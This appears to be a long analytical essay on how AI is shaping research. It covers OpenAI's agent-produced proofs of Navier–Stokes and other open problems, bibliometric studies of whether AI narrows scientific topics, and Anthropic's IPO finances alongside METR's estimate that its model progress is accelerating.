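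The researchers also gave the agents easier problems, including the breakdown question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers. They then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and put the Euler solution into the prompts. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version.

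The group that succeeded had received ideas from the others, so the researchers' decisions may well have affected the outcome, as the tool model predicts for a single project.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, prices the full 300 billion at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same rates, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. The prize is $1 million, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it.

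OpenAI spent millions of dollars partly because it believed a false rumour that somebody had already solved the problem. The rumour went back to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a different problem, the breakdown question for the Euler equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had worked together for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster describes the work as a private collaboration with no involvement by Anthropic.

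Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably still have tried Millennium problems with this model before long, since it had tried them with an earlier one in the summer. But it might have started later, with fewer agents. The economic-process model explains why a rumour about competitors could set off such an effort within hours, but not why the effort went to fluid flow. That depended on what the agents happened to solve and on the researchers' judgement of it.

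After finishing its checks on 6 September, OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and offered to release the two results together. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI also offered him the chance to write the paper on OpenAI's proof, but wouldn't accept Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor. Buckmaster and Alpöge hurriedly published their own results instead.

### 372 results on 6 October

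Four weeks later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to an internal model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, as fully solved and claims to have solved special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems it posed and span most areas of mathematics.

According to OpenAI, almost all of the results came from one agent that had received one prompt, as reported in Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If this is accurate, OpenAI's researchers did not provide easier problems to start with or set up groups to share ideas, as they had for Navier–Stokes a month earlier. People chose what to ask and were not involved again until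 there was a proof to look at.

Choosing the problems mattered less than usual because a list of 4,000 has room for nearly every well-known one. It probably made little difference whether a particular employee cared about a given conjecture. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it had compiled the list.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. For the other 362, outsiders have to trust the company that the prompt was little more than the problem. The wording could matter a great deal, because a sentence suggesting that a conjecture is false, or naming the branch of mathematics where a counterexample might lie, could have saved a model hours of searching in the wrong place. Mathematicians searched in the wrong place for decades on the unit distance problem.

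The cost is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Leech and colleagues translate this into 1 to 20 million tokens and then, "very very roughly", into $100 to $1,000. The range is wide because the number of tokens in an hour of thinking can vary greatly. We also can't infer an internal model's cost from a public price. Willison's calculation implies a price of $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, at which 1 to 20 million tokens would cost $50 to $1,000.

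The estimate covers only successes. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. Even at that price, many university departments could afford a few such results a year if they had access to the model, though hardly any could have paid for Navier–Stokes.

One of the best-known results, on the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had excluded only a thin, narrowing region within that range. OpenAI's model proved that none lies above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The paper is 199 pages long, and Leech and colleagues take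 OpenAI's remark about the procedure to mean that the proof took the model far more than three hours. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

### How far the October proofs were checked

That proof has a complete formal version, which somebody outside OpenAI has also checked by computer. Leech and colleagues found complete formal proofs for 42% of the results, or about 156. Kakaes puts the share at about a third. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs as it obtained them, so the two counts may be from different times.

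A formal proof guarantees that its conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the conclusion is the conjecture people had in mind. In Lean, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero, so someone who forgets to exclude that case when translating a conjecture could end up with a statement that is much easier to prove or refute than the original. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. The statement about the zeta function leaves little room for such a mistake, because it is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Other conjectures may need many new definitions before anyone can state them.

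By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. These were under 5% of the 372, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level. But four days is a short time to find errors in 722 papers, and some of the papers depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, which settles a question related to the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed either, so an error in one of them could invalidate the proof of a much more famous theorem.

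Mathematicians had some say in how OpenAI released the results. The company consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and says it drew on the group's recommendations. It set rules for revising and citing the papers and published the number of problems it had attempted, which it hadn't done in August. It also promised to pay for workshops for studying the results. These changes came within a month of the medallists' declaration, but they didn't reduce the volume of results. OpenAI released more in one evening than anyone could read in a year, which many mathematicians found distressing.

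OpenAI's three releases differ mostly in how much people did while the system was working.

| | Ten results, August | Navier–Stokes, September | 372 results, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problems? | OpenAI, without explaining how | OpenAI, after hearing a rumour | OpenAI, which posed about 4,000 |
| What did people do during the work? | OpenAI gave no details | Set easier problems, moved agents, passed on ideas | Almost nothing after the prompt |
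| What did it cost? | About $2,000, leaving out failures | Millions of dollars | Perhaps $100 to $1,000 per result, leaving out failures |
| Which results had formal proofs? | All ten | The main result | About 42% |
| Who decided when to publish? | OpenAI | OpenAI, after contacting a rival team | OpenAI, with outside advice on the form |

### The Riemann hypothesis and matrix multiplication

Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, six weeks after OpenAI released its partial result. Anthropic had already published an attempt by Claude in August, according to Schneier on Security. So both companies had been targeting the hypothesis for months. Its fame makes their interest unsurprising but does not fully explain why both spent money on it in the same season.

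Four days later OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows and n columns. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a method in October that takes about n^(9/4) steps, then proved in November that no method can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. For a table with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

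Outside researchers have proved the faster method again. This is a valuable check, but they knew that the method existed and roughly how it worked, so their proof is little evidence of when they would have found it unaided.

### Why companies work on mathematics

OpenAI has given several reasons for this work. It wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on its models' progress and tell the world what to expect from the next ones. With the October results, it argued that testing unreleased models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists. It has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best models. In *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an episode of the company's podcast, a speaker calls mathematics "the perfect benchmark", and the host promises to explain why you need it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

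Alberto adds a reason to do with training. It is easy to check whether a mathematical answer is right, so a company can automatically reward a model for right answers, which it can't do with essays. Mathematics is therefore one of the subjects in which a company can improve a model fastest, even if nobody there cares about the theorems.

None of these reasons involves wanting to know whether a fluid can break down. They would apply equally to any other well-known hard problem with a checkable answer. I think the stated reasons are sincere because they fit what OpenAI did. It declined a prize worth a fraction of the probable cost and published its proofs where anyone could use them for free. Both choices make sense if it expected to gain publicity and a better model.

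The labs have largely converged on mathematics, as the economic-process model predicts. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in the field. But mathematicians chose the problems. Erdős posed the unit-distance problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute selected its seven prize problems in 2000, before any of these labs existed.

### Would somebody else have done it?

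Google DeepMind was doing similar work to OpenAI in the spring. The day after the unit-distance announcement, according to a commenter at Understanding AI, it released a paper on an AI system that had tried nearly every open Erdős problem that already had a formal statement, along with many conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The system settled 5% to 10% of them. The commenter believes that unit distance had no formal statement, in which case DeepMind's system would never have tried it. The choice to work only from existing formal statements may be why the two labs missed each other's results.

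In the same thread, one reader writes that somebody obtained five of OpenAI's ten August results with Claude Fable, and a reply identifies the person as Alpöge. Neither commenter gives a source or says when he did it, what he typed, or whether he had read OpenAI's proofs, which were already public. The claim is plausible given what Fable had done with the Jacobian conjecture, but it is unconfirmed.

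Even if the claim is true and he hadn't looked at the proofs, he still knew which ten problems an AI system could solve. In October OpenAI got results for about 9% of the problems it posed, and at that rate a model would solve about one in ten open problems picked at random. Solving five of the ten he knew about would therefore suggest that Anthropic's model was close behind OpenAI's. It would not suggest that Anthropic would have found those five results on its own, because it would first have had to try those problems, probably among hundreds of others.

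Knowing which result to try to prove also helps. OpenAI had to divide its agents between proving that fluids stay smooth and proving that they can break down. Anyone who started a week later could have put every agent on the second task. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone else's agents to find it. He wonders whether a rumour of a proof might have the same effect in mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes case suggests that even a false rumour can.

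The two Euler results are probably the best evidence of replaceability. Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the version with an outside force in mid-August, and OpenAI's agents solved the version without one about three weeks later. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. The two efforts may therefore not have been wholly independent, and because they solved different versions, neither could have exactly replaced the other.

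Smaller companies are also working on mathematics. Kakaes reports that a startup called Physical Superintelligence has announced a proof of an important 2009 conjecture in quantum computing. Another, Axiom Math, has written a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. If one frontier lab gave up mathematics, others would presumably get to most of the famous problems within months. The delay could be much longer for the less famous problems among OpenAI's 372, because a rival would need a reason to try them. But a lab that poses thousands of problems at a time needs little reason to include any particular one.

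### The attempts nobody reports

Famous successes are a poor guide to how such research usually goes. A lab that solves 40% of 25 problems and a lab that solves 1% of 1,000 would both announce ten results. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempts lets us tell these cases apart for October, but we can only guess the number of attempts for August.

We also hear little about problems that labs considered but did not pursue or, apart from some findings in cryptography, about proofs they finished but did not release. These cases would be some of the most useful for judging the tool model, because they would show a company choosing against its own interest in publicity. A list of announcements omits any that were kept quiet, so it makes the labs look more driven by competition than they may be.

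Of the people in these cases, Buckmaster most clearly wanted a slower release. He and Alpöge had a formal check of their Euler result by 22 August, but the AI-written proof was almost unreadable, and they wanted to spend weeks rewriting it so that other mathematicians could learn from it. They gave up that plan in early September, when they found out what OpenAI had done. Neither was raising money for the project, so the prospect of losing credit for a year's work seems to have been enough to make them release sooner.

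## Publication data: what scientists study once they use AI

Very few scientists are competing with OpenAI to prove a theorem. Most choose their own subjects, within the limits of their grants and equipment, and anyone can count the resulting papers. If scientists direct AI as they would any other instrument, its spread need not change what they study. But if rewards and available data determine their choices, many scientists choosing separately should move toward the same subjects.

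### Do AI papers cover less ground?

The best-known evidence of such a drift comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Nature*. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding mathematics and computer science. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%, and its labels matched experts' labels fairly well on a sample. Most of these papers used older machine learning, such as image classifiers, because chatbots arrived only in the last few years of the data.

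Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But as a group, their papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used software that gives each paper 768 coordinates, placing papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline and measured the distance from their average position to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the procedure a thousand times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers, and it was shorter in all six disciplines.

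Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but their measurement can't support that claim. The figure is a distance, so it doesn't mean that science lost 4.63% of its topics. It also compares AI papers with other papers, when the question is how science with AI differs from science without it. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers on fifty topics and gains ten AI papers on three of them. The AI papers cover a narrow range, but the field still covers fifty topics. It becomes narrower only if the researchers who used AI would otherwise have studied something rarer. Any two papers that describe training a neural network also share some vocabulary, which could bring them closer together in the imaginary space even if their topics differ.

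Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another less when that work used AI. There were 22% fewer such citations relative to the number of possible pairs (ten papers form 45 pairs). This second finding is harder to explain by vocabulary. The later researchers seem to crowd around a popular result without building on one another's work.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also found that AI papers were more concentrated by topic, using a simpler measure and 227 million works. In most fields, the share of papers in the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher for AI papers than for others. The study used a language model to identify AI use from abstracts, which missed many cases. In about 348,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE, the model found AI use in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of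 the abstracts. If the full-text count is right, nearly three-quarters of the papers that used AI were in the comparison group.

Papers on a narrow range of topics can still be original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that in a sample of over a million publications, AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. The measure of creativity combined novelty with citations. Papers that applied an existing AI model did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted a model to their own subject introduced more new concepts.

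### More papers and wider reading

Hao and colleagues found the threefold difference in output by comparing different people. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues followed the same people over time in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite old abstracts to learn which words it tends to use, then looked for those words in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted an author as an adopter from the first manuscript that looked machine-assisted.

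Researchers who adopted language models increased their output, relative to similar researchers who hadn't, by 36% in the repository that covers physics and mathematics, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences. The increase was 89% for biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions. Language models probably save the most time for people who write in a second language.

The adoption date is a weak point. Someone who writes one paper one year and six the next has more chances to be flagged by the detector in the second year. The recorded adoption date would therefore tend to coincide with a burst of output even if the model had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

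They also found that adopters began to read more widely, becoming 11.9% more likely to cite books and citing slightly newer and less famous work. Better evidence comes from February 2023, when Microsoft added an AI chat to its search engine, Bing. Readers who reached preprints through Bing then opened books 26.3% more often, relative to readers who came through Google. Most of them presumably hadn't chosen Bing for its AI. But a scientist can read more widely while working on a narrower problem.

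### Broader scientists in an unchanged field

Some newer work finds that scientists are publishing in more fields. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average number of fields each scientist published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

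This is compatible with science as a whole narrowing. If one scientist works on topic A and another on topic B, and later both work on A and B, each has doubled their range but the field still covers the same two topics. In Zheng and colleagues' data, though, publications also became more evenly spread across topics, so scientists don't seem to have broadened their range by all moving to the same few.

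Others find little change that they can attribute to AI. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined 47,959 articles and found that the range of topics within a single paper had been shrinking slightly since 2010, long before ChatGPT. It found no consistent break from earlier trends after 2022, and subfields that had used more AI didn't clearly change more than the rest.

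*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the words and technical terms in pairs of papers. By this measure, topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. Much of an apparent sharp fall in health and life sciences after 2022 disappeared when the analysis excluded 105 stock phrases. Biomedical papers contain a lot of standard text about matters such as publishing, which makes papers on unrelated diseases look more alike.

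Nearly all of these papers predate research agents, but agents may not broaden research either. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) examined ideas that agents generated from shared sets of starting papers and found that they did not substantially extend the range of research.

### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

AlphaFold provides a cleaner test, because its predictions arrived suddenly and helped with some proteins much more than others. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. Working out a structure in a laboratory can take years and cost $100,000. Only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure by then. The predictions added little to what biologists knew about those proteins but gave them new information about the rest.

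Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on proteins with and without an experimental structure from 2017 to 2024. Research on both groups grew at similar rates before AlphaFold's release in 2021. Afterwards, basic research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35 to 40% if we look only at 2024. Papers about these proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that something else caused the shift.

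Before the shift, proteins with known structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein as those without. If one protein gets ten papers a year and another gets one, a 25% relative increase brings the second to 1.25.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar change among biologists who determine protein structures experimentally. The share of their projects that targeted novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. Most of the change came from papers that cite AlphaFold and from proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence.

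Sun and colleagues explain that an AI tool might lead scientists towards or away from unfamiliar problems, depending on how much it improves the chance of success on those problems and on familiar ones. Suppose a project on a familiar protein has a 50% chance of success and is worth 1 if it succeeds, while one on an obscure protein has a 10% chance and is worth 2.5. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.25, so a scientist picks the familiar protein. A tool that raises the chances to 60% and 30% changes the expected values to 0.6 and 0.75, so the scientist switches. A tool that raises them to 80% and 12% gives 0.8 and 0.3, which makes the familiar protein even more attractive.

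As in Gans's model, the people who build a tool can change what a field studies without giving anyone instructions. DeepMind and its partner, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, withheld predictions for viral proteins for safety reasons. DeepMind also made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Hill and Stein compared short proteins on either side of that cutoff. Research on those with predictions grew about 14 times as much, but the sample was small and the estimate is extremely imprecise.

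Laboratories kept determining protein structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release, though many now use its predictions as a starting point. Hill and Stein suggest that keeping up this rate may be inefficient, since tenured experts might prefer the work they trained for. If so, it is a small example of people resisting a cheaper method because their jobs are secure. Early-stage drug research did not shift towards the newly predicted proteins within three years. Hill and Stein think more basic research may have to come first. Their data also leave out experiments that companies kept private.

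### Who takes up AI

The main difficulty, except in the AlphaFold studies, is that scientists choose whether to use AI. If laboratories with large collections of data adopted it first, and were already working on popular subjects, their AI papers would cluster on those subjects even if AI hadn't changed anyone's plans.

Two studies provide direct evidence of this kind of selection. Zheng and colleagues matched authors by career stage, field, country group and output, and found that those who later used AI most in their writing had worked in more fields before 2023. The gap then widened, so AI may have reinforced an existing difference. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

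Comparing projects by the same researcher removes some of this problem. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for grants from the two main US funders of academic science, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It uses confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two universities, and the abstracts of all public awards from 2021 to 2025. When the same researcher relied more on a language model, the project was closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Going from light to heavy use lowered an award's rank for distinctiveness by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH.

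To check whether this was only a matter of style, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing their content. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the ideas themselves seem to have become more conventional. It remains possible that researchers write up their unusual projects themselves and use a model for the routine ones.

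*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares authors at institutions in English-dominant settings with authors elsewhere, who probably had more to gain from help with writing. It does this without identifying who adopted AI. After 2022, the second group's novelty fell by about 0.18 standard deviations relative to the first, which erased most of its earlier lead. But the study had only two earlier years of data to check whether the groups were already converging.

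The remaining weaknesses differ from study to study.

| Study | What it compares | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, on output | AI users with non-users, including a check on people with similar early careers | Users may have more ambition or better data |
| Hao and colleagues, on topics | AI papers with other papers in the same discipline | Authors may have picked the subject before deciding to use AI |
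| Kusumegi and colleagues | Authors before and after adoption, relative to non-adopters | A busy period makes detection more likely |
| Zheng and colleagues | Matched heavy and light users of AI writing | The heavy users were already broader |
| Qian and colleagues | Different projects by the same researcher | People may use AI more for routine projects |
| Hill and Stein | Proteins with and without earlier structures | Something else may have favoured neglected proteins after 2021 |

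The study that best accounts for selection effects found that the range of research topics broadened, but it concerns a specialised system that DeepMind built for one problem. The grant data are the best evidence on chatbots, and they suggest some narrowing. I don't think the literature supports a single answer for all kinds of AI.

### Companies' share of models and compute

By 2021, companies were building nearly all of the largest AI models, although universities still produced most of the papers at leading AI conferences. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that the share of these papers with an industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

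It is less clear whether academics also follow companies' choice of subjects. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that AI research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and was more influential. Researchers at companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute. We would expect this if companies set the agenda, but academics may also have taken up deep learning because it worked.

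The bibliometric studies are themselves evidence that researchers can use a company's model without adopting the company's agenda. Hao and colleagues identified AI papers with BERT, which Google developed. Kusumegi and colleagues used a model from OpenAI. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran one from Alibaba for about 92 hours on 96 chips at a public supercomputer in Barcelona, and used it to criticise the hype around AI in science. All three studies depended on company models, but nobody at those companies seems to have chosen the research questions.

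### Convenience or reward?

Hao and colleagues looked for reasons why AI use was so uneven across topics. They found that it was strongly related to the availability of data, but had almost no relationship with a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. Scientists seem to use AI where it is convenient, but *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago summary from co-author James Evans's research group, blames "local incentives" for pushing them to optimise what they already know.

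Both explanations can fit the same paper. A biologist may choose a subject with plenty of data because a quick publication will help with promotion, or because the data are there and the work is pleasant. The title, abstract and references would look the same. If many biologists do this, the field narrows whatever their reasons, so we can't conclude from the narrowing alone that market pressure caused it.

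Grant proposals with heavier use of language models were less distinctive at both NIH and NSF, but their chance of funding was higher only at NIH, by about 4 percentage points. If applicants had been responding to an actual reward, we might expect the shift only at NIH. Its presence at NSF as well suggests that conventional ideas come most easily when a model trained on existing text helps with the writing. But applicants can't see these statistics, and many may believe that both agencies reward caution.

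Money also influences what is convenient to study, often after a long delay. AlphaFold was trained on structures that scientists had determined experimentally since the 1970s. At $100,000 each, the roughly 130,000 unique public structures would have cost about $13 billion. Biologists can now explore neglected proteins cheaply because funders spent decades paying for data on other ones. A funder that wants AI to help with a neglected subject could pay for data on a smaller scale, without persuading any scientist to change their values. In terms of directed technical change, the funder would lower the cost of one line of research instead of raising the reward.

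To separate the effects of convenience and reward, we would need to change one while the other stays the same. A funder could release a large dataset on an unfashionable subject without offering any new grants. If researchers moved to that subject, convenience would be the better explanation. The funder could also raise the rewards for a second subject without adding data. Comparing scientists who have permanent jobs with those who need another grant to stay employed would also help, because the first group can more easily ignore rewards.

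The influence of companies would need a separate test. OpenAI has offered free access to 100,000 scientists, and it could make such a test possible by assigning some of the places to whole departments by lottery. Researchers could then compare what the winning and losing departments published over the next few years. They should also ask everyone beforehand what they hoped to study, because publication records contain only the projects that people chose.

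## Company records: whether AI research now pays for and speeds up itself

The economic-process model would be supported by a feedback loop in which better AI models bring in revenue and investment, the money buys compute, AI systems use the compute to speed up research, and the research produces better AI models. Until autumn 2026, outsiders could do little more than guess how strong these links were. Then Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares, and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks measuring the pace of research inside the company. Most of the good evidence is therefore about Anthropic.

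### Who pays for the research

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's October filing. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $17 billion for the third quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Operating result |
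|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

Growth slowed a lot in the third quarter, though a 47% rise every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. These are probably the most reliable numbers about the loop, because a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing.

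It is less certain that better models caused the growth. Usage-based payments made up 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. They had evidently found more work for Claude, but this may be because the models improved or because customers learned how to use them. The accounts don't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, so its revenue covered all its operating costs, including research. In the third quarter, revenue fell $567 million short of those costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion spent on short-term compute. Without that purchase, Anthropic would have made about $4.4 billion on the same revenue, although it may have needed the extra compute to earn that revenue.

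The net loss for the first half of the year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but about $72 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar securities. The company is in good shape on cash, having raised $141 billion and still holding $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By that count, investors have paid for surprisingly little of the research so far.

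OpenAI's revenue is harder to estimate. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $100 billion a year by July. Anthropic's quarterly figures around that time correspond to between $46 billion and $68 billion a year, which would leave OpenAI with roughly $32 billion to $54 billion. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The link between models and revenue may therefore be much stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

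Investors have been willing to put in more money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion by selling shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

Labs compete for this money as well as for customers. When Anthropic first filed to go public, analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* argued that going first could be decisive, because investors might not be willing to fund two such large offerings at once. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the company, reads the October filing as Anthropic telling investors that its core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic is making much the same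 argument to investors that Barnett and colleagues made about automation in general.

### Buying compute faster than the grid can grow

In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent 48 cents, according to Huxiu. Each dollar of that spending now brings in over three times as much revenue as in 2025, which leaves more money to buy compute.

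The company has already promised to spend that money and much more. Rijo reports that the November version of the filing lists $895.4 billion in compute commitments. Summaries of the October version give totals from over $530 billion (Huxiu) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz), so the total seems to depend on what is counted. Huxiu says the commitments cover eight to ten years. If Anthropic spread $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year, while its annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion.

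Anthropic's present research roughly pays for itself, but its future research will only if revenue keeps growing. The company's compute contracts also affect how much control people have over the research. People at Anthropic freely chose to sign them, but a company that owes $90 billion a year can't easily decide to stop growing. Unless it can cancel the contracts or resell the compute, each one makes it more expensive to slow down later.

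But a lab can't use the computing capacity it has contracted for until the data centre is running. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst explains that a lab without enough compute has to limit usage, temporarily turn away new customers, or pay more for scarce capacity elsewhere. The analyst would like to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is under construction and when it will have electricity.

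In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Enlit World reported about 485 terawatt-hours for 2025, which implies growth of between 15% and 16% a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in a single quarter.

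The agency names slow grid connections as a limit, along with shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and developers won't build all of them. Compute can grow faster than electricity because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. One lab can also outbid others for the available supply, but the labs can't all do that at once. The supply of power and hardware seems to be the link least able to keep up with the rest, which agrees with Forethought's view that making more chips is slow.

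### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working at Anthropic. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

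The public part of the estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

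Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could be explained by one big jump, with progress at the same pace before and after it. Including the newer, unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace more likely, but outsiders who watch product launches can't see this evidence.

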